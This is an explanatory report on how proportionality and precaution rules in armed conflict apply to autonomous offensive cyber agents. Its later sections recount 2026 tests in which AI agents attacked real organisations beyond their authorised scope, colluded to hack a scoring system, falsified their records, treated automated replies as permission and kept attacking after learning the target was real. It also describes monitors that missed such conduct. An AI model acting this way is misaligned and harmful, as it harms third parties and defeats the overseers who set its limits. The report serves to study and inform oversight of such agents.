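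0.95 × 10 + 0.05 × 1,000 = 59.5 user-hours.

An agent that compares the most likely outcome with the limit will go ahead, because 10 is less than 40, but one that uses the expected harm will refuse. If the planners specify only "no more than 40 user-hours", they leave this choice to the software, perhaps without realising it.

The treaty does not settle this question. It refers to harm that an attack "may be expected" to cause, which is ordinary language, not an instruction to calculate an average. But a commander who knew of a one-in-twenty chance of 1,000 lost hours could hardly claim to have expected only 10.

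Using the average is safer, but it makes the decision depend on a probability that nobody knows very well. With these figures, the expected harm reaches 40 when the chance of the bad outcome is about 3%, so an analyst who estimates 2% and a colleague who estimates 5% will disagree about whether the operation may go ahead. To show by testing alone, with 95% confidence, that the chance is below 3%, engineers would need to run about 100 trials in a realistic copy of the network with no bad outcomes.

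A limit on expected harm can also permit an operation with a small chance of disaster. A one-in-10,000 chance of losing 100,000 user-hours adds only 10 user-hours to the expected loss, so an operation with an expected loss of 10 from its other effects totals about 20 and still passes. Planners who find that risk unacceptable can set a second limit on the worst outcome they consider credible.

If an agent carries out 20 operations like the first one and checks only the most likely outcome of each, the predicted losses in its log will total 200 hours. The expected total is 1,190 hours, and if the operations are independent, the chance that at least one goes badly wrong is about 64%. A human team might take a year to carry out 20 operations and notice the problem after the first bad one, but an agent might finish them all in a weekend. The agent therefore needs a limit on the running total of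 lost hours as well as on each action.

### Ceilings set in advance

If military advantage and civilian harm can't be measured in the same unit, planners can still avoid having an agent compare them. In *Out of the Loop*, an early article on autonomous weapons, Schmitt and Thurnher (2013) suggested that people could set in advance the most civilian harm a weapon may risk against a particular kind of target. They doubted that machines would soon be able to judge military advantage by themselves, so people would set the limits conservatively and adjust them as the situation changed.

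Planners can set a ceiling on harm in advance if they make it low enough. They estimate the smallest advantage the attack could plausibly bring, then choose a level of harm that would not be excessive even for that advantage. The agent only has to forecast the harm and compare it with the ceiling. It will turn down some lawful attacks, because harm above the ceiling might still be proportionate, but planners can have it refer attacks above the ceiling to a person. This ceiling does more than the old American cutoff values, which determined when a commander had to ask for approval but did not imply that every attack below them was proportionate.

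The main objection is that military advantage can change or disappear during an operation. Suppose the point of disabling the air-defence server is to protect an air raid, and the raid is cancelled because of fog. The attack on the server now brings no advantage, so any civilian harm is excessive. An agent with a ceiling of 40 would still go ahead on an estimate of 10. The planners' reasoning about the smallest plausible advantage was sound when they did it, but they assumed that there would be a raid.

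As with the ceasefire talks in the earlier example, the agent is unlikely to detect the change from inside the network. Planners can solve part of the problem by tying the permission to its purpose. For example, the agent might act only between 1 and 4 a.m., when the aircraft are due, and only after receiving a message that they have taken off. It would then hold back if fog grounded the aircraft, but it would still act if they took off and then turned towards a different target, unless someone remembered to tell it.

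The legal problem is smaller when the military advantage rises after the ceiling is set. If the raid turns into the rescue of a surrounded unit, for example, an agent that keeps to its ceiling will refuse an attack that a commander would have approved. The refusal does not put the force in breach of the proportionality rule, but soldiers could die because of it, which is a serious reason not to set ceilings absurdly low or make them hard to raise.

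People's judgments also go out of date. A pilot ten minutes from the target does not usually reconsider what the strike is worth to the campaign. But headquarters can call the pilot back, and the law requires people to cancel or suspend an attack that becomes excessive. A ceiling that nobody revisits is least reliable in a long operation, where the plan has the most time to change.

### The server shared with the hospital

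In the hypothetical operation, analysts estimated the harm for a standalone server, but the agent has now found that it also runs a hospital's booking system. Suppose 30 hospital staff use that system at any one time during the day. A six-hour outage would take away 180 user-hours, far above a ceiling of 40, so the agent refuses and reports, as intended.

At night, perhaps only five people use the system. The same outage then amounts to 30 user-hours, and the attack falls within the limit. But those five may be the staff who admit emergency patients, and an hour without the system could matter much more to them than to a daytime clerk moving appointments. Because a user-hour counts the same for every user, user-hours are easy to add up, but a limit based on them can allow an attack when patients are at greatest risk.

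Planners could correct this fault with a rule that any medical system counts as over the ceiling, however many users it has. The rule is blunt, because a hospital with a good paper backup may lose very little. But the agent would only have to recognise a hospital system, without working out how the hospital copes when the system is down.

The agent could instead make a fresh estimate on the spot. American doctrine includes a similar "field" estimate for physical strikes, which a forward observer or an aircrew makes when time is short. The Joint Chiefs of Staff call it a degraded form of the method that may increase the risk. An agent inside the network might count the connected users more accurately than any analyst, but it would have no table of what usually happens to patients when a booking system stops.

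If the second server can take over the first one's work within ten minutes, the attack gives the air raid only ten minutes instead of six hours, and even 30 user-hours of disruption at a hospital may be excessive. The ceiling doesn't account for this because the planners assumed there was only one server. The agent has seen the second server but may not understand how it affects the raid, and the commander, who knows what the raid needs, won't know about the server until the agent reports it.

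A commander who knew both facts might call off the attack. The commander might instead reasonably accept 180 user-hours of delayed appointments if the second server is a training copy, a dozen aircraft are about to fly through that unit's airspace, and emergency admissions do not depend on the system.

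## Which precautions can be built in, and which must be chosen during the operation?

Article 57 of Additional Protocol I requires precautions even when an attack passes the proportionality test. A commander may decide that 180 lost user-hours at the hospital would not be excessive, but if the force can stop the air-defence software and leave the booking system running, with little disadvantage to itself, it must do so.

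Planners can build some precautions into a tool before they know what it will encounter. For instance, they can leave out any code that would let the tool copy itself, or program it to restore the server after six hours. Other precautions involve choosing among options that appear only once the agent is inside the network. Article 57 calls for both kinds, and much of it depends on what is "feasible".

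### How much "feasible" demands

The usual definition of "feasible", practicable in the circumstances at the time, leaves a lot open to interpretation. When Britain signed the Protocol, it counted anything relevant to the success of military operations among those circumstances. Quéguiner (2006), in *Precautions under the law governing the conduct of hostilities*, writes that this seemed to let armies put their own interests first. Britain added humanitarian considerations to the list when it ratified the Protocol.

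In *Autonomous Cyber Capabilities Below and Above the Use of Force Threshold*, the American law professor Margulies (2020) writes that a precaution can be impracticable because of cost, technical limits, the wish to save a weapon for later, or the risk of revealing it to the enemy. Exposure is a serious concern with cyber tools because many stop working once an opponent has studied them. Margulies expects such excuses to weaken as a technology becomes cheaper and more common.

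The standard also allows for honest mistakes. A committee that examined NATO's 1999 bombing of Yugoslavia for the war crimes prosecutor thought that a few failures did not necessarily make precautions inadequate if they usually worked. Quéguiner adds that repeated failures oblige a force to change its precautions. That obligation should arise sooner for agents than for pilots, because a hundred copies of one agent may all make the same mistake.

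### Constant care and the choice of means

Quéguiner argues that the duty of constant care, though it reads like a preamble, is binding on its own because it covers more than attacks. For an agent, that includes the steps it takes to reach its target.

Built-in precautions would limit every step the agent takes, for example by capping the load it puts on machines it passes through and banning changes to their files. The agent would also need a safe default for lost contact. Jensen quotes Chris Jenks and Rain Liivoja, who write that an unmanned aircraft should not crash into civilian property when its radio link fails. For an agent halfway through a clinic's network, the equivalent is probably to stop all activity there.

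Built-in limits don't cover kinds of harm that nobody thought to list. An old medical device, for example, might freeze when any unfamiliar program contacts it, however lightly. No one can take precautions until someone notices that the device has frozen, and by then the agent may have moved on to other systems.

Planners can settle more in advance under the next duty, which is to choose means and methods that avoid or at least minimise civilian harm. Four properties of the tool matter most:

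- **Effect.** The tool can stop a service but has no function for deleting data.
- **Reach.** It cannot spread, and it acts only on machines that pass a fixed test.
- **Duration.** A timer ends the outage.
- **Reversibility.** It keeps whatever it needs to put the server back as it was.

Engineers can test all four on a copy of the target and enforce them outside the agent. They resemble the proposed treaty limits that the ICRC (2026) supports for autonomous weapons. But the proposal would also restrict the "situations" in which a force uses such weapons, which is much harder to specify in a configuration file.

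Duration and reversibility have to go together. Margulies gives the example of a denial-of-service attack, which floods a website with traffic until it stops responding. The site recovers when the flood stops, but nothing in the method makes it stop, and an attacker with enough machines can keep going for months. Even a short outage can do permanent damage, for example to investors who cannot sell while a price is falling. A booking system that comes back on time does not bring back a missed operation. (Reversibility has a military price too, since an outage that is easy for the attacker to undo may be easy for the enemy to undo.)

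Methods depend more on the circumstances. Quéguiner recalls that the Allies bombed factories in occupied Europe when the workers were away. In 1991, pilots attacking bridges in Iraqi towns were advised to fly along the length of the bridge, so that a bomb released too early or too late would fall in the river instead of on houses. Stopping only the air-defence software is a similar precaution. Planners can write "use the narrowest action that achieves the outage" into the tasking, but the agent must then work out which action that is. For example, stopping one program may cause the whole machine to restart, which would also interrupt the hospital's software.

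Legal writers also disagree about whether a force must use its most precise weapons. Most leave the choice of weapon to the force, within the limits of proportionality. Quéguiner argues that a state need not buy the most precise weapons on the market, but that once it has them it must use them where practically possible. If a cyber force has one tool that stops a single service and another that crashes the whole machine, he would require the narrower one whenever it is enough to achieve the objective.

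### Verifying, choosing and warning

The duty to verify targets is the easiest to build into the agent, which can check the system against the target file just before it acts. That check misses changes in how the system is used if they leave no trace on the machine, so someone outside the network has to keep watching for such changes and have a way to pass on what they find.

Forces already use predetermined criteria when a target appears suddenly. Quéguiner accepts this as long as practical precautions remain possible. He also cites Iraq in 2003, where collateral damage assessments reportedly worked rather well for targets planned in advance but often failed for emerging ones because there was too little time. An agent could run through a checklist faster than those staffs did, but it would not necessarily have better information. American forces in that war traced enemy leaders through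 their satellite phones, and critics pointed out that finding a phone does not establish who is carrying it. Similarly, a login to a military account does not establish who is using it.

When several military objectives offer a similar advantage, Article 57(3) requires the attacker to choose the one that can be attacked with the least danger to civilians. Quéguiner gives the example of choosing between bombing a telephone exchange and cutting its transmission lines far from any town. He expects the duty to matter more as communication networks decentralise.

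Planners can encode this as a ranked list of alternatives and tell the agent to take the least harmful one available. But the best alternative may not be on the list. Suppose the agent finds that the air-defence unit reaches the shared server through its barracks router, which no civilian uses. Disabling the router would probably achieve the same outage and spare the hospital. An agent that must leave unlisted systems alone cannot take that option, so a rule that usually protects civilians would here put them at greater risk. The agent could report the router, and a person could add it to the list.

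Jensen thinks this clause favours autonomous systems, because machines can wait longer and gather more information before choosing. That is a fair argument for letting an agent search for alternatives, but whether two targets offer a *similar* advantage depends on the commander's plan, and the agent may have seen only a few lines of it.

Attackers must give effective advance warning of attacks that may affect civilians "unless circumstances do not permit". Circumstances often will not permit warning of a cyber attack, because a defender who knows what is coming can disconnect the server. The attacker must still consider each time whether a warning is possible, and Quéguiner insists that warning remains the rule even though modern attacks depend on surprise.

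The agent could send the hospital a prepared message ten minutes before the outage. The message might look like a scam, and staff would probably ignore it. Or they might phone the company that runs the server, which would alert the air-defence unit. A warning can also fail if the attack comes much later. NATO warned the Yugoslav authorities on 12 April 1999 that it would attack the Serbian radio and television tower in Belgrade, but attacked only on 23 April, when the threat no longer seemed plausible. An agent that sends its message on schedule and then waits three days for a clear route would repeat that mistake. Planners can write the message beforehand and tie its sending to the outage, but someone has to judge on the day whether this hospital's staff will believe it and whether secrecy still matters.

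### Stopping, and tools that nobody can stop

An attacker must cancel or suspend an attack when it becomes apparent that the target is not military, that it has special protection, or that the civilian harm would be excessive. This rule could be coded as a list of conditions that stop the attack, such as a medical system on the machine, a hardware mismatch, or more users than expected. An agent relying on that list would miss anything that only someone who knows the wider war would find odd.

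On 14 April 1999, NATO aircraft had already attacked a convoy in Yugoslavia several times when planners began to have doubts, because Yugoslav forces did not usually travel in such large convoys. According to Quéguiner, they suspended the operation for more than 20 minutes and sent a slower aircraft to look. It found civilian vehicles among the military ones, and NATO called off the attack. Nobody would have thought to write "stop if the convoy is unusually long" into a tasking beforehand. (He adds that the doubts should have arisen before the first wave.)

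Stopping can also do harm. An agent that halts halfway through shutting down a database may leave it more damaged than if it had finished, so designers have to choose where it can safely pause. When several agents work together, one stopping may also affect whether the others should continue. Quéguiner discusses an army that must destroy every bridge over a river to halt an enemy advance. If one bridge is left standing, destroying the others may harm civilians without halting the advance. Similarly, if ten agents must disable ten servers and one stops because its server supports a hospital, the other nine need to be told before they act.

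All of this assumes that someone can reach the agent. If a state builds one with no communications link, nobody can intervene when someone discovers the hospital. The state would then escape a legal duty by saying that human intervention was not feasible, even though its own design decision made it so.

A state can reasonably argue that it need not build in a communication link for recalling a cyber agent. The law has never banned missiles on the ground that they can't be recalled. If a state need not buy the most precise weapons, it is hard to see why it must build a link. A link can also expose the agent to the defenders, and tactical concerns like this count in deciding whether a precaution is feasible. And if lawyers rule out an agent that can't be recalled, the commander may use a bomb instead, which could do more harm to civilians.

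But the planners chose the tool before the attack, when a version they could still contact during the operation may have been practicable, and the duty to choose less harmful means already applied to them. Brehm (2019), in *Targeting people*, a paper for the British campaign group Article 36, argues that an attacker "must be in a position to" assess the expected harm and to suspend or cancel the attack. On that view, an attacker who has given up the ability to stop has already failed in the duty. The clause on cancelling supports her reading because it does not contain the word "feasible". It does, however, contain "becomes apparent", which again raises the doubt about whether facts that only the agent has seen are enough to trigger the duty. Even Jensen, who would let the machine do the cancelling, calls the ability to cancel "at least in part a design requirement", to be tested in the weapons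 review.

The objection to unreachable agents seems stronger when the force owned a reachable version, or could have added a link cheaply and without exposing the operation. It is weaker when any contact would have revealed the agent. Even then, planners must count the extra harm expected without a link, because the proportionality clause has no exception for infeasible precautions. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the server turns out to be shared, in which case the attack would deprive civilians of 600 user-hours, and that people with a link to the agent would catch four in five such cases. The expected harm is 12 user-hours with the link and 60 without it. Under the earlier ceiling of 40, planners could approve the agent only if it had the link.

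### Margulies's four precautions

Margulies proposes four precautions to address the weaknesses of autonomous agents. Small changes in their inputs can produce arbitrary results, skewed training data can bias them, and people trust their reasoning too much even though they find it hard to follow. He illustrates the precautions with three invented states, Arcadia, Pacifica and Ruritania.

**Reconnaissance** involves mapping an adversary's networks before any clash, partly to gather information for training the agent. Margulies argues that a state must spy in this way where feasible. In a hypothetical example, Arcadia hides software in Pacifica's government networks so that it can tell whether Pacifica or Ruritania launched an attack and respond on a similar scale. If Arcadia could not get such access, and had no other good reason to expect a precise response, using the agent would be presumptively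 disproportionate.

He would require this even if a human agent had to carry a thumb drive into Pacifica, although the Tallinn Manual's experts disagreed on whether that would violate Pacifica's sovereignty. His defence covers espionage that only copies data, but Arcadia's software can also attack. If Pacifica's engineers found it, they would have little reason to treat it as a precaution.

**Coordination** means using different systems to check one another, including at least one that monitors the main agent. If Pacifica disguises a government network to evade one recognition method, another may still identify it. Margulies cites the two Boeing 737 Max crashes, in which software acted on a faulty reading from a single sensor. He expects the extra checks to take little time.

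How much a second checker helps depends on whether the two checkers make different mistakes. If each wrongly clears 5% of hospital systems and their errors are independent, both will wrongly clear only 0.25% of them. If both learned from the same files and fail on the same hospital systems, the figure is still 5%.

**Repair** means helping to fix collateral damage, usually by supplying a patch (a software change that removes the fault). For example, a fictional state, Arcadia, might accidentally damage systems in Ruritania, admit it and send a patch. Margulies suggests a neutral go-between, modelled on the ICRC, for adversaries who would not accept software from each other. A prompt patch reduces the harm that counts against the attacker, but losses suffered before it takes effect still count.

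**Review** means examining how the agents performed and changing them. Margulies wants the reviewers to be independent of the chain of command and to include civilian engineers. They would vary the agent's inputs to find out what caused a mistake. After an attack on the hospital's server, for instance, they could test whether the agent would have stopped if the booking system's name had been more obvious. He also wants them to ask whether the force should use such agents at all, a question that doesn't arise about soldiers when a soldier's conduct is investigated.

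On one view, precautions can be taken before or after the action, because there may be only seconds to take them during it. A state under cyber attack cannot start mapping its opponent's network in those seconds, but it could have done so the year before, and it can send a patch the next day.

In return for taking the precautions, a state would get what Margulies calls a "margin of appreciation", a term from European human rights law for the latitude that judges leave to governments. It would apply to self-defence and to countermeasures, which are otherwise unlawful acts that a state may take to make another state stop breaking the law. Margulies relies on a 1978 arbitration between the United States and France. France had blocked flights to Paris that switched to a smaller aircraft in London, and the United States threatened to stop all Air France flights from Paris to Los Angeles. The tribunal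 held that the threat was not "clearly disproportionate" and treated the comparison between the threat and the original wrong as approximate. Margulies argues that if victims had to match the original wrong exactly, they would do too little for fear of overstepping, which would reward whoever struck first.

But giving states latitude to respond quickly and autonomously could also excuse carelessness, so he argues that states should have to earn it. If a state mapped the network beforehand, it has evidence that any extra damage was not intentional or negligent.

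Margulies acknowledges that only part of this is existing law. In his view, the law expressly requires precautions in armed conflict. Outside armed conflict, taking precautions is evidence that a response was proportionate, but an independent duty to take them in self-defence and countermeasures is only emerging. He finds support in the Pentagon's Law of War Manual, which says that cyber operations should not inconvenience civilians unnecessarily even below the threshold of force, though another commentator, Gary Brown, regards that sentence as American policy. Making the precautions a condition of the margin, compulsory spying and the more independent reviews are all proposals. He concedes that repair is the least practicable of the four and the furthest from current law, and offers a version without it.

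The margin would not help the commander in the hypothetical operation, because Margulies does not extend it to proportionality in armed conflict. He claims instead that a state which takes his precautions in armed conflict would comply with the rule on precautions in attack. That seems too generous, because reconnaissance comes before the operation, and repair and review come after it. Only coordination works while the agent is running, and it is software checking software. A second system might well detect the hospital and make the agent pause, but someone would still have to choose between disabling the router, stopping only the air-defence program, warning the hospital and calling off the attack.

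## Do today's agents keep to the targets they are given?

Target lists, harm ceilings and stop conditions protect civilians only if the agent obeys them. In 2026, AI companies and testers published several accounts of agents that attacked systems they did not have permission to act on. All of these accounts involve commercial models in tests, mostly of hacking ability. There is much less public evidence about military agents.

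### How often agents left their scope

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, has twice measured whether agents keep to their targets, the first time by accident. Between 25 and 28 July, it asked agents to find hidden data in a simulated company network. It gave them live internet access to download tools and switched off the cyber classifiers, the filters developers use to block hacking. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs with seven models. In 10 of those runs (8%), an agent acted against real people or organisations, with 19 such actions in total.

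Anthropic's Mythos 5 accounted for 17 of the actions and strayed from its targets in 9 of its 43 runs (21%). OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol strayed in 1 of 35 (3%), and the other five models never did in 44 runs combined. Those 44 runs are only limited evidence that the five models keep to their targets, because agents that stray in 5% of runs would still have about a one in ten chance of a clean record.

The 8% is a fair description of those four days but a poor estimate of how often agents stray in general, partly because the runs weren't independent. One agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and reused the accounts it had left behind. Most of the 19 actions came from a sustained effort by one Mythos 5 agent, which tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used invented identities to pressure its maintainer. The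 maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting harm.

The second test was deliberate, and AISI ran it entirely in simulation. It measured how often an agent completed a supply-chain attack against software outside its scope. Such an attack reaches a target by corrupting software that the target gets from someone else. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had not yet released, completed one in 29.2% of runs, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% and the older GPT-5.5 in none. AISI had again switched off the classifiers. AISI thinks the test's main weakness is that a model may behave differently once it detects signs of a simulation. This could bias the figures in either direction, because the model might be more careful if it thinks it is being tested or less careful because nobody can get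 hurt.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) presents Astra as less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate security and safety restrictions overall. This and AISI's finding can both be true, because AISI measured one kind of attack in one kind of scenario. But an overall average is of limited use to a planner who needs to know what the agent will do when it cannot reach its target by the approved route.

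The failures have three main causes, and several incidents had more than one.

### When people get the scope wrong

In some of the July runs, AISI's staff had misconfigured the instructions, so the agent wrongly concluded that it could solve the task only by going outside the intended scope. According to OpenAI, the instructions named the networks the agent could attack and several systems it had to leave alone, but they did not explain what it could do on the internet. In this report's terms, the tasking had a target list and a no-strike list, and almost everything on the internet was an unforeseen system.

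Anthropic made a similar mistake. On 30 July it disclosed that its Claude models had broken into the real systems of three organisations during tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that the instructions described the environment as a simulation without internet access and set no limits on where Claude could look for the hidden data. But the environment was connected to the internet because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the outside firm that built the tests.

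Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access and found these incidents in six, or about one run in 23,500. That is far below AISI's 8%, probably in part because an agent that can finish its task inside the test network has little reason to look elsewhere. Anthropic's search had also missed some transcripts, the step-by-step records of what an agent did. Anthropic later found a fourth incident, from January, and then searched about 481 million transcripts without finding another case as serious.

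A target list that told the agent to act only on the named systems would prevent many failures of this kind. Anthropic thinks Claude would probably not have gone onto the internet if the instructions had clearly explained which systems were in scope.

But someone has to write the list correctly and connect the agent to the right network. Specialists at both organisations got this wrong, and AISI made another setup error in a test it published in December. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that the agents started with more access to internal systems than the researchers had intended. This time AISI had turned the internet off, so the agents could not reach anyone outside.

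The December test measured capability, not whether agents respect limits, but it does show how long they can now work alone. Both Astra models took control of a well-defended simulated network in every completed run, with a median time of 15.4 hours for GPT-6.2 Astra and 42.6 hours for GPT-6 Astra, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026). An agent like this could act on a mistake in its tasking for a day or more before it reports back.

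Runtime approval might not have prevented the Anthropic incidents. If Claude had stopped to ask whether it could attack the company it had found, Anthropic's staff might well have assumed the company was fictional and agreed, because they believed the test had no internet connection. A person can catch an error in the tasking only with information from outside the tasking. In a military operation, for example, an analyst could look up the system's owner before answering the agent's request.

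### When the agent mistakes a real system for part of the exercise

In one of Anthropic's tests, the fictional target company had the same name as a real website. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching the simulated target, then found the real company and attacked it instead. The model eventually acknowledged in its written reasoning in all four runs that the company was real, though in two it explained this away by supposing that the company must be part of the exercise. Recognizing that the company was real did not lead it to stop in any of the four runs.

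Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that OpenAI models mistakenly broke into a real website that had the same name as their fictional target. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that in AISI's July runs, Mythos 5 mistook two software developers unrelated to the test for legitimate targets because keywords and network names happened to match.

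Planners would call these failures of positive identification. The agents had a rough idea of what the target should look like and accepted something that resembled it. Target descriptions allow this kind of error. A target list with current addresses or cryptographic keys would have ruled out the company with the same name.

Runtime approval could also have helped, depending on what triggered the request. Anthropic found that Opus 4.7 almost never questioned its assumption that the real company was in scope, so telling it to request approval when in doubt would probably not have led it to do so. A rule requiring approval before it touched any organisation not named in the tasking would have applied whether or not it was in doubt.

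Two other models concluded that the internet they were using was simulated. Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public library, and 15 real systems ran it in the hour or so it was available. Early in the run, the model correctly noted in its reasoning that this would be a real attack if the internet were real. It then decided the internet was simulated, partly because the systems' clocks showed 2026, which it took as a sign of staging. An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, but stopped when it worked out that the company was real.

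In July, Anthropic considered its three incidents closer to operational failures than to model failures, because the models had acted on false information. It changed its mind in September and now thinks the models tended to dismiss evidence that the internet was real when accepting that evidence would have meant giving up the task. It also regrets making strong claims about what Claude believed based on what Claude wrote.

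To tell an honest mistake from one that suits the model's task, researchers can correct the mistake and see whether the behaviour changes. Anthropic restarted its models partway through the original runs with altered evidence. Opus 4.7 went ahead much less often when given clues that the attack on the real company was unauthorised. Clearer signs that the internet was real made Mythos 5 more likely to mention possible harm but did not meaningfully change its actions, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The research model carried on in most of its reruns, so its original decision to stop may have been luck.

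On 23 October, AISI published a more worrying follow-up on its own July incident. Its researchers gave Mythos 5 a summary of the run so far, edited to say that the target was a real person unconnected with the test. The model attacked just as often, according to The Indian Express' *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*. In some cases it agreed that the attack would be harmful and then carried it out.

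Anthropic also replayed that incident. Kumari, in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*, reports that Mythos 5 attacked in 83% of replays and three other models attacked in 0–13%. The replays began at a point in the transcript from which the original run had gone on to attack, so the 83% is not comparable with AISI's 8% or 29.2%. The four models can still be compared with each other, because they faced similar conditions.

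Better information would probably have stopped Opus 4.7 in many cases, but it would have stopped Mythos 5 much less often. So a good part of what looked like mistaken identity was the agent persisting with its task.

### When the agent recognises a limit and crosses it

The clearest case is the July attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on a set of hacking tasks, some of which had faults that made them impossible. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which three outside researchers produced for the evaluation organisation METR, reports that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another found a way to communicate, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. These agents seem mainly to have wanted to learn how the automated scorer worked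 so they could get passing scores on tasks they could not do. They recognised in their reasoning that the attack was out of scope but took part anyway.

Seven hundred agents out of tens of thousands is a few per cent at most, but the share was well over half among agents that used the shared message board. A force that tested its agents one at a time could measure a low failure rate and still see hundreds fail together once they could exchange messages.

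The investigation had limits. The researchers spent only six days at OpenAI. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the published text, though METR is satisfied that any important removal was disclosed. The researchers had more than a thousand very long transcripts to read and relied heavily on AI agents that they describe as often unreliable.

AISI's simulation with Astra provides more direct evidence on target lists. AISI rewrote the instructions so that only the listed, local parts of the environment were in scope, but Astra still occasionally completed attacks on simulated internet targets, according to Help Net Security. The word "occasionally" suggests that the list helped, though it did not stop all the attacks.

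Planners need controls outside the agent, such as fixed access rights and network filters that block every address not on the target list. Making the list longer or clearer won't prevent this kind of failure, because the agent already has the information it needs.

Runtime approval can also work, but only if the agent cannot act without it. In AISI's simulation, Astra often asked for permission before attacking and received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement. It sometimes took this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply probably wasn't written by a person. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 never asked for permission. Astra's requests were not a safeguard because nothing prevented it from going ahead without approval. In a military operation, separate software would have to block the action until an authorised person approved it.

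The person approving an agent's targets would also need evidence that doesn't come from the agent. The agents in the Hugging Face attack looked for ways to falsify their own records, and METR found small falsifications in roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. Anthropic found that a monitor that reads a model's written reasoning would have missed the Mythos 5 package incident, because the monitor accepted the model's claim that the internet was simulated. A commander who read the same reasoning might make the same mistake.

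Many of these agents also could not complete the task by the intended route. The 2026 incidents suggest that an agent is especially likely to break its limits in that situation. An agent would face the same situation in the hypothetical operation against the air-defence unit's server, where the planned routes are closed and the only one left runs through a neutral country.

Planners can reduce the risk by accepting failure as a result, so that the agent can report that it cannot reach the server and end the operation. In Anthropic's fourth incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into third parties' systems after it could not abort its task. Letting agents stop would not prevent every such attack, though. In some of AISI's July runs, agents attacked outsiders even though they had the instructions needed to solve the task properly.

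### How far the tests apply to a military agent

A common response to these incidents is that the testers had removed the safeguards. The software developer Simon Willison found it "entirely unsurprising" that agents with open internet access and no cyber classifiers attacked real targets. Anthropic calculates that the classifiers on its released model Claude Fable 5 would have blocked its three main incidents. It also says its new live monitors reliably catch such behaviour.

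A filter that blocks hacking is a good answer for ordinary customers, but a military force cannot put one on an agent whose job is hacking. In this respect, AISI's tests are closer to a military operation than to normal commercial use. The force would need a filter that allows attacks on approved targets and blocks all others. AISI is introducing similar monitoring for its own tests, which can block out-of-scope actions as they happen.

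The tests also differ from military operations in that they are puzzles with fictional targets. A model that has solved thousands of them may treat anything it can reach as part of the exercise. A military agent would have a validated target file and an explicit statement that the systems are real, which might well prevent some of the failures seen in 2026. However, Mythos 5's behaviour after AISI told it that its target was real is a reason not to rely on this.

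Some of the differences make the military case harder. AISI could turn the internet off for its December test, but a force has to send its agent into other people's networks. The force can route the agent's traffic through a gateway that allows only approved addresses, but the gateway can't control what the agent does from a machine it has taken over. The political stakes are also higher. Help Net Security reports that in September Australia's prime minister confirmed that an OpenAI agent had broken into the country's Medicare statistics portal and accessed non-public files. If a military agent did that to an adversary during a crisis, the adversary would have good reason to think the attack was deliberate.

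Newer models may behave better, but the evidence is mixed. In a simulated version of the package incident, Anthropic found that Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The two newer models did so only after stating, correctly, that their environment was simulated. In AISI's simulation, however, OpenAI's newest model did worst. A force that replaces the model inside its agent can't assume the old test results still apply. Even new tests that found no failures would not be enough, since OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

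Army Cyber Command, the US Army's cyber force, says that none of its agents has strayed from its assigned targets. This is notable because the agents are military, but its weight as evidence depends on how many runs the command has made, how hard the tasks were and how closely anyone checked the records. If agents strayed in 2% of runs, there would still be about a 13% chance of seeing no failures in 100 runs. Failures can also go unnoticed for months. The two organisations that Anthropic reached in July had not detected the intrusions, and Anthropic did not find its own January incident until after the start of August. A clean record over several thousand fully reviewed runs, including some in which the agent could not reach its target by any approved route, would be strong evidence that the command's controls work.

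## What can a person add when the agent meets an unforeseen system?

An agent that obeys every limit in its tasking will still come across systems that those limits don't cover. Planners can give it a general rule for unforeseen systems, such as leaving them alone and reporting them, but they can't decide in advance about a particular machine they don't know exists. Runtime approval postpones that decision until people know about the machine. An analyst can then look for other intelligence on it, a lawyer can advise on whether it is a lawful target, and a minister can decide whether an attack is worth the diplomatic trouble.

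A rule to leave such systems alone already protects them, though, without human involvement. A person mainly adds the power to make an exception, which could matter a lot in the hypothetical operation against the air-defence unit. If the second server can take over, the approved attack achieves little unless someone permits an attack on both servers. Someone could also spare the hospital's booking system by permitting the agent to disable the unlisted barracks router.

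Four kinds of discovery would justify a request:

| Discovery | What the agent can report | What a person can add |
|---|---|---|
| An unlisted system that looks like a target | Its software, traffic and user names | Other intelligence on its owner and purpose, and a proper validation |
| Civilian use of an approved target | Which civilian services it runs, and how many people are connected | How badly those people would suffer, and what the attack is worth tonight |
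| A route or target in a third state's network | The address and the country of registration | Legal advice on sovereignty and neutrality, and a political decision |
| An effect larger than estimated | Which other systems have stopped | Whether to try again, and whether to warn anyone |

A commander might take a few minutes to weigh the hospital's bookings against an air raid. Analysts could take days to validate the second server, and a foreign ministry might never answer a question about the third country. When an effect turns out larger than estimated, there is no time for these steps because civilians keep losing service while people confer. Planners therefore have to choose the agent's first reaction in advance, such as restoring the server.

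### The Army's plans for ECHOTRIBBLE

In October 2026, Sam Biddle of The Intercept reported on documents about ECHOTRIBBLE, a US Army programme to build AI agents that attack adversaries' networks. According to Help Net Security's *US Army is developing AI agents that could strike enemy networks*, Army Cyber Command runs the programme and is developing the agents with a defence nonprofit, the Cyber Fusion Innovation Center. The center writes on its project page that the agent "must operate with minimal human oversight". According to a document for contractors, the programme is mainly for offensive missions. The agents should report back as little as possible, hide any transmission they need to make, and destroy themselves afterwards.

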